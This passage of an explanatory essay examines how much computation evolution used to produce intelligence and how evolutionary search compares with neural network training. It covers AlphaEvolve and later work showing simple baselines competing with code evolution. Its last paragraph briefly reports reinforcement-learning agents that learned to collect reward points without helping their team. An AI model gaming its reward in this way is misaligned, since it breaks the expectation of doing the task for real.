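| Neurons in each, taking the fruit fly as typical | 10⁵ |
| Neurons in all animals, with a tenfold allowance for the rest | 10²⁵ |
| Operations per second to simulate one neuron | 1 to 10¹⁰ |
| Length of the process | 1 billion years |

A computer would need to perform between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second to finish in one year. Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ as the lower end, but their own inputs multiply out to 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶, and they thought even a century of progress at the usual rate would not be enough.

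Shulman and Bostrom also thought an engineer could produce intelligence with much less computation than repeating evolution would take. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵.

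The best-known later figure comes from a 2020 report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals are alive at any time, each with a nervous system that performs about 10,000 operations a second, like a nematode worm's. Over 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), this comes to 10⁴¹ operations, or 3 × 10¹⁷ times as many as were used to train GPT-3. Shulman and Bostrom's range, converted from a rate into a total, runs from 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹, so Cotra's figure is close to the low end.

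Cotra's report used the evolution estimate as an upper bound on the computation needed to develop AI, and gave it little weight among several other estimates. One of those, in Epoch AI's summary, counts only the computation a single human brain performs as it matures, while the evolution estimate covers the whole history of animal life.

Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the figure covers only neurons. Animals evolved in a world that gave them something to perceive and react to, and a program would have to simulate that world too. One reply in the forum discussion was that simple games, played for an enormously long time, might do instead. Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar point. They thought an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Neither side can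 test this, and the answer could change the total by many orders of magnitude.

Other critics think the figure is too high. A limit based on the energy that animals can get from food comes to about 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, a fifth of Cotra's total. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### Whether evolution was lucky

All these figures cover a single successful run. If evolution produces intelligent life on only one suitable planet in 1,000, a success takes 1,000 runs on average, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ becomes 10⁴⁴. Our existence is surprisingly weak evidence about the odds, because any species that asks about them must live on a planet where evolution succeeded.

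Shulman and Bostrom compare two ways to reason about this. Suppose there are a million suitable planets and two theories that seem equally plausible beforehand. Under one, every planet produces a civilisation, and under the other, one in 1,000 does.

- The self-sampling assumption tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Under both theories, every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet, so the theories remain equally likely.
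- The self-indication assumption adds that observers should favour theories on which more observers exist. The first theory has a million civilisations and the second has 1,000, so the first becomes 1,000 times as likely.

The second way of reasoning suits anyone who hopes that intelligence is easy to evolve, but it supports that conclusion with almost no reference to the evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people may find this objectionable.

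Under the self-sampling assumption, abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence, because our existence did not require them to evolve in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses independently developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use, which makes it less likely that these were lucky accidents. This evidence doesn't help us judge the steps that evolution took only once on Earth, which include the first nervous systems and the last stretch to human intelligence.

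Evolution therefore remains good evidence that a generic method can produce a general learner, as Clune argued. The amount of computation required is hard to infer from evolution. It could be far below 10⁴¹ operations if an engineer can avoid evolution's waste, or far above that if evolution on Earth was lucky.

### Two ways to keep the accounts

Once a network has been trained, the average cost of solving N problems with it is

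s₁ + T/N

Counting only the work done after training means counting s₁ and ignoring the rest. This favours Cannell and Gwern, because a trained network can answer questions in moments that would otherwise take a long search. Yudkowsky's test allows this way of counting, though he was probably thinking of the untrained method.

Counting the training as well favours Yudkowsky's verdict only while N, the number of problems, is small. In the earlier example, training took a million units of resources and reduced the amount needed per problem from 1,000 units to one, so the trained network uses less in total from the 1,002nd problem onwards. Goertzel's 2002 definition ignores resources, so whether training is counted affects only his later measure, which adjusts for them.

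N alone can't show that a learner is general, because a general learner has to help with many kinds of problem, and a billion chess moves are all one kind. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* reports nine hours of training for chess, 12 hours for shogi (Japanese chess) and 13 days for Go. Each game had a new network, so the chess training didn't help with the others. At 5,000 chips, the training took about 45,000, 60,000 and 1.6 million chip-hours. Judged by total compute, the chess network is therefore a specialist. The method looks much better, since it produced a superhuman player of each game from little more than the rules, whereas people had worked on chess programs for decades. A model that covers many subjects can spread its training compute over all of them, and transfer reduces the compute needed to add another.

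The compute needed for a given result also falls over time. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her forecast, puts the real gain at about 200% a year and attributes most of the forecast's failure to this error. Over ten years, the first rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 14, and the second by about 59,000. The total compute is therefore not a fixed property of neural networks. People found the better algorithms, so Yudkowsky could fairly say that part of the fall came from human intelligence.

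However we count the computation behind learning, we should count it the same way for people and machines. If we divide Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations for evolution among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, each person's share is 10³⁰, more than three million times what GPT-3's training used. Networks look uniquely wasteful only if we count their training and leave out human evolution. There is a practical case for leaving it out, because evolution's work is finished and doesn't have to be repeated, while a company has to pay to train each new model. But language models benefit from evolution too, since they learn from text that people wrote.

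Total cost per kind of problem is the better measure of whether a method makes a wide range of problems easier in practice. It includes training but counts it once, rather than once for each user. A large trained model can do well by this measure. Most evolutionary algorithms start from scratch on every problem and leave behind only a single solution, so they do badly unless each solution is very valuable.

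## What evolutionary search contributes

Most of the evidence that a generic method can produce broad ability comes from neural networks. Evolutionary algorithms need to be judged separately, and their record changed sharply when researchers began combining them with language models.

### Circuits but not software

In the 1990s the computer scientist John Koza established genetic programming as a field. His group evolved designs, many of them electronic circuits, that he considered competitive with those of human engineers. The group's runs took 3.4 days on average. One that lasted 28.8 days on a 1,000-node machine produced two patentable inventions. Koza reported that the results became more numerous and more intricate as computers got faster, which fits Yudkowsky's concession that evolution can solve a wider class of problems with more computing power.

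Circuits suit evolutionary search because a computer can simulate them accurately and so score every candidate reliably. Critics object that such methods can learn about the real world only as far as the simulation is accurate, and that accurate simulations are rare outside fields like electronics. The objection is sound, but it applies to any method that gets its scores from a simulation, including AlphaZero, which needed the exact rules of chess to play against itself. Language models avoid this limit by learning from what people have already written.

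Software turned out to be much harder to evolve than circuits. As of 2018, nobody had evolved a program from scratch, without human help, that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to write. The evolved programs in published research contained at most two nested loops. Becker and Gottschlich's *AI Programmer* took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi" and about 6 million to evolve one that prints "I love all humans".

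The second program took about 1,000 times as many generations for 15 more characters. If the algorithm had been guessing letters and spaces blindly, the factor would have been about 3 × 10²¹, so partly correct output must have improved the score. When the task is to print a known sentence, each correct character can raise the score. Most useful programs offer fewer such small improvements, because a small random change usually breaks a program, and crossover moves code away from the context it depends on. Writing a score that captures everything a complex program should do can also be as hard as writing the program.

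AutoML-Zero, a 2020 system by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, is a partial exception. It started from empty programs and built machine-learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations. Evolution found small neural networks together with the backpropagation that trains them, so one generic method produced another that is far more efficient. But people supplied the tasks and the scoring, and the main discovery was a short algorithm they already knew.

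### Slopes from scores alone

Evolution can also train a network in place of backpropagation. In an evolution strategy, the program makes many slightly altered copies of one network, scores them all, and moves the original's weights towards those of the copies that did well. The tripling network shows why this works. At a = 1 and b = 2, backpropagation gave slopes of −4 for a and −2 for b. Suppose we instead raise or lower each weight by 0.1 and look only at the errors.

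| Change in a | Change in b | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 2.31 | 0.476 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 2.09 | 0.828 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 1.89 | 1.232 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.71 | 1.664 |

The average error is 0.652 when a is higher and 1.448 when it is lower. The difference of −0.796 over a distance of 0.2 gives a slope of −3.98. The same calculation for b gives −1.96. These two slopes, estimated from four scores, are close to the exact values that backpropagation computed in a single pass. With millions of weights, however, the effect of each one is hard to separate from the others, so the estimate needs many more copies.

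In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolutionary search to train networks to play Atari games. According to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, this took three to ten times as much experience as standard reinforcement learning, and an even larger multiple on harder problems. The gap is smaller than one might expect, given that evolutionary search doesn't use backpropagation.

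One reason is that simple reinforcement learning also gets poor information from a game. The essay describes a program that plays 100 games of Pong with 200 moves each. If it wins 12, it makes all 2,400 moves from those games more likely and all 17,600 moves from the lost games less likely, including the good ones. Backpropagation then calculates exactly how to change the weights, but the program judges each move only by whether it won that game.

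*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu et al., 2025) used an evolution strategy to tune language models with billions of weights and reported better results than reinforcement learning in several respects, including the number of samples needed. Each trial requires only a forward pass, which saves the memory that backpropagation needs for intermediate results, but each update requires many trials. The strategy also only had to adjust networks that had already learned a great deal through gradient descent.

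### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve gives evolution a different source of knowledge. A language model writes the mutations. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The person can add background material, such as equations or research papers.
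2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent. A fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a stronger one makes occasional, better suggestions.
4. The system runs the new program and scores it, starting with easy tests so that it can discard bad candidates cheaply.
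5. The result goes into the database, which keeps a varied collection as well as the best programs, and the loop starts again.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%. Its most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve's takes 48 and, like Strassen's, also works recursively on larger matrices. The search program that found it took 15 mutations to develop.

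AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used smaller language models and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. In Yudkowsky's terms, a good language model shortens the distance between one program and a better one, because it is far more likely than a random mutation to propose a useful step. Comparing sample counts overstates the saving in computation, since AlphaEvolve's models take more computation to run and a single candidate can take hours to test.

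Much of the search happens inside the evolved programs. For many problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that looks for the answer, gives it a time limit such as 1,000 seconds, and scores the best construction it finds. One compute-heavy call to the language model can thus start a lightweight search through millions of candidates. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, suggest that searching for programs also helps because many elegant mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while the countless mediocre ones may not. Using programs as candidates therefore biases the search towards simplicity.

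AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of the 67 problems it was applied to and improved on several. For one problem, it found a general construction, a second AI system proved that the construction works, and a third turned the proof into one that a computer can check. AlphaEvolve worked well when a smooth score guided it towards the answer and sometimes struggled otherwise. Evolutionary search had the same limit before language models proposed the mutations, so their knowledge makes improvements easier to find but does not make up for a score that fails to reward gradual progress.

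### Taking out the selection

It is hard to tell from these successes how much the evolutionary part contributes, because a strong language model might have found the same programs without it. Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing one component at a time. On matrix multiplication, the results got worse when they

- gave the model the same starting program every time, which they call "no evolution"
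- left out the background information in the prompt
- used only a small language model
- let the system change only one part of the program
- stopped the model from improving its own instructions.

They tested the first two changes on a sphere-packing problem and again found worse results. They published the results as curves averaged over three runs, without stating the size of each effect.

In the "no evolution" test, the model no longer sees earlier programs and the system no longer favours the better ones. Because both change at once, the test can't show whether selection matters or whether the model only needs to build on its previous work.

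Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, separated the two. Their first baseline asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Their second also shows the model some of its earlier programs, but picks them at random from those that ran without errors. Both choose a winner at the end, but neither favours high scorers along the way. They compared these with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. These are six of the results, with AlphaEvolve's published values for reference:

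| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Building on random earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
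| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circles packed in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second baseline did so on six. With 50 programs per problem, each baseline also beat ShinkaEvolve in eight of ten programming contests. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, so luck may explain some of the differences. But if selection during the search caused most of the success, the baselines should have lost clearly.

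The sphere problem is the main reason not to generalise, because AlphaEvolve's 593 is far above the other results. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap does not prove that selection made the difference. But the problem may need a long series of improvements that $20 can't buy. Gideoni and colleagues think their results also hold for much larger budgets, and cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple system competed with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

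Other comparisons suggest that the design of the search still matters. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat the open-source systems ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. *LEVI* (2026) claims that a stronger search can substitute for a larger language model. Both claims are compatible with the results of Gideoni and colleagues, because one evolutionary system can beat another even if simple sampling also does well.

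### What the edits change

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the intermediate programs as well as the final scores. They recorded 121 runs of 100 search rounds each, across four such systems, and classified every edit. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Structural changes, efficiency gains and the use of outside software libraries were rarer but more likely to improve the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

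The final program was a median of only six steps from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming problems. Most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. This leaves less room for cumulative selection than the word "evolution" suggests.

But even a short chain can matter, because a system that keeps each improvement can look for them one at a time, as with the lock whose dials click. This advantage shrinks when a language model can write a program with several of the improvements at once, as happened in some of Gideoni and colleagues' independent samples.

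Evolutionary search can also select candidates that scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design procedures for a small language model to follow on competition mathematics. All the automatically chosen procedures lost more than 10% in accuracy on new questions, while asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5%. The searches had picked procedures that happened to score well on a small, noisy test. Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar problem in programming contests, where ShinkaEvolve improved its public score on one task but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

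### The model's knowledge and the user's

The language model's ability matters more on harder problems. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much per unit of text. On a simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it still cost less overall. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing the two sometimes worked better than using the expensive model alone, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions were more varied.

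People supply some of the knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and several hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. The system found its previously published solution in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

How people state the problem can matter even more. AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, the same methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

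Reports differ on how long this human work takes. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most, but their team included experts who knew both the mathematics and the system. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The contrast with older genetic programming is the clearest sign of the language model's importance. The loop of variation and selection is much the same, but random edits produced toy programs, while a language model's edits produce software that Google uses. The comparison isn't controlled, because computers also became faster in the meantime. The baselines also suggest that the model is important, since they keep it and do well without most of the evolution.

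The scorer is still necessary because a language model generates many wrong or mediocre programs, and running them is the only way to tell which are good. On many of these problems, evolution may therefore help mostly by picking the best candidate at the end, with selection along the way becoming more valuable as solutions require longer chains of improvements.

### More handles for change

Evolution would be a better candidate for a general learner if it could make its own later steps easier. Yudkowsky thought biological evolution had done so. In June 2002, two months after the argument with Goertzel, he rejected the claim that complex systems are necessarily harder to improve. He wrote that complex organisms offer evolution "more and more handles", because a mutation in one gene can change many parts in a coordinated way.

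Suppose a longer leg requires changes to bone, muscle and nerves, and each change has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring. If the three are independent, the chance of all three occurring together is one in a billion. But if one gene controls the growth of the whole leg, a single mutation with a one in 1,000 chance may be enough. The gene makes longer and shorter legs easier to reach, so it works like a piece of expertise in Yudkowsky's sense.

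He expected few easy improvements to remain, at least in human intelligence. His "Algernon's Law" holds that any simple enhancement is probably a net evolutionary disadvantage, because otherwise evolution would most likely have produced it already.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, compare the evolution of links between traits to learning. When selection repeatedly favours two traits together, it can also favour genes that link their development, so that later mutations tend to change both at once. A neural network can learn an association in much the same way, by strengthening the connection between units that are active together.

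In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested this idea with simulated gene networks that control development and evolved under changing conditions. When new conditions shared a structure with the old ones, the evolved networks could combine features they had produced before in new and suitable ways. Noise and a penalty on connections between genes helped, just as similar measures help neural networks avoid memorising their training examples.

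Like all learning, this kind depends on the future resembling the past. If one gene sets the length of both left and right legs, an animal that needs legs of equal length can adapt quickly, but one that needs unequal legs can't use that gene. Many evolutionary algorithms can't learn this way at all, because their programmers fix how a string of bits represents a solution.

A programmer can let an evolutionary algorithm evolve its own search procedure, but testing each change to the procedure means running a whole search with it. AlphaEvolve has slightly reduced the computation needed for its own later work. It uses Google's Gemini models to write mutations, and it sped up a calculation used in training those models by an average of 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. This saving doesn't show that the next discovery will be easier to find.

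### Too few bits to design a mind

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone will create AGI by copying what evolution did. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he considers an outer search that designs an inner learning algorithm the programmers don't understand. Evolution produced the brain this way, and each brain then learns about the world within a single lifetime.

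Byrnes's main objection is that each test would take too long. A candidate has to learn about the world from scratch before anyone can tell how intelligent it becomes, and he expects this learning to take at least weeks or months. The outer search would therefore get very little information in the time people are willing to wait.

Suppose a test takes a month and shows only whether the candidate is better than the last one. Ten years of tests yield at most 120 bits of information, enough to encode 15 characters of text. Testing 1,000 candidates at once and keeping the best yields about ten bits a month, or 1,200 in ten years. A few hundred lines of code contain roughly 100,000 bits, so the search could adjust some settings in an algorithm that people had written, but it could hardly design a new one.

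Programmers do better because they learn more from each test than its score. They can look at what went wrong, form a hypothesis and check it with a small experiment. An automated search can also use small experiments, as AutoML-Zero did, but then it selects algorithms that are good at small tasks. Those may not be the algorithms that could learn about the whole world.

Byrnes also expects an opaque design to run slowly. A large neural network mostly multiplies matrices, so if the inner algorithm needs to sort a list, the search has to find a roundabout way to do it with those operations. A person who knew what the algorithm was doing could use an ordinary sorting program, which might be faster by many orders of magnitude.

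The first objection is much weaker against gradient descent, which gets far more information from its training data. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3's training had produced a model with some ability to work things out, but he doubted that such a model could keep building new knowledge without further changes to its weights. He argued that a model that already knows a subject gains less from learning how to learn it, and that the programmers would have to solve the problem of learning twice, once in the training method and once in the trained model. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence that training can produce a capable inner learner.

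AlphaEvolve avoids the second objection because it evolves ordinary code, which can call a sorting program when needed. Google chose it over deep reinforcement learning for assigning jobs to machines partly because engineers could read and debug the result. But AlphaEvolve uses a language model's knowledge of programming in every mutation, so it is no longer the blind, opaque search that Byrnes argued against.

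Byrnes allows an outer search the smaller role of tuning a learning algorithm that people have designed. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes how DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game. The agents did most of their learning within matches, by reinforcement from frequent rewards such as points for taking a flag. Between matches, the system replaced weak agents with copies of better ones, mutating their settings and how much they valued each kind of point. Selection was based only on winning, the actual goal, and corrected agents that had learned to collect points without helping their team.
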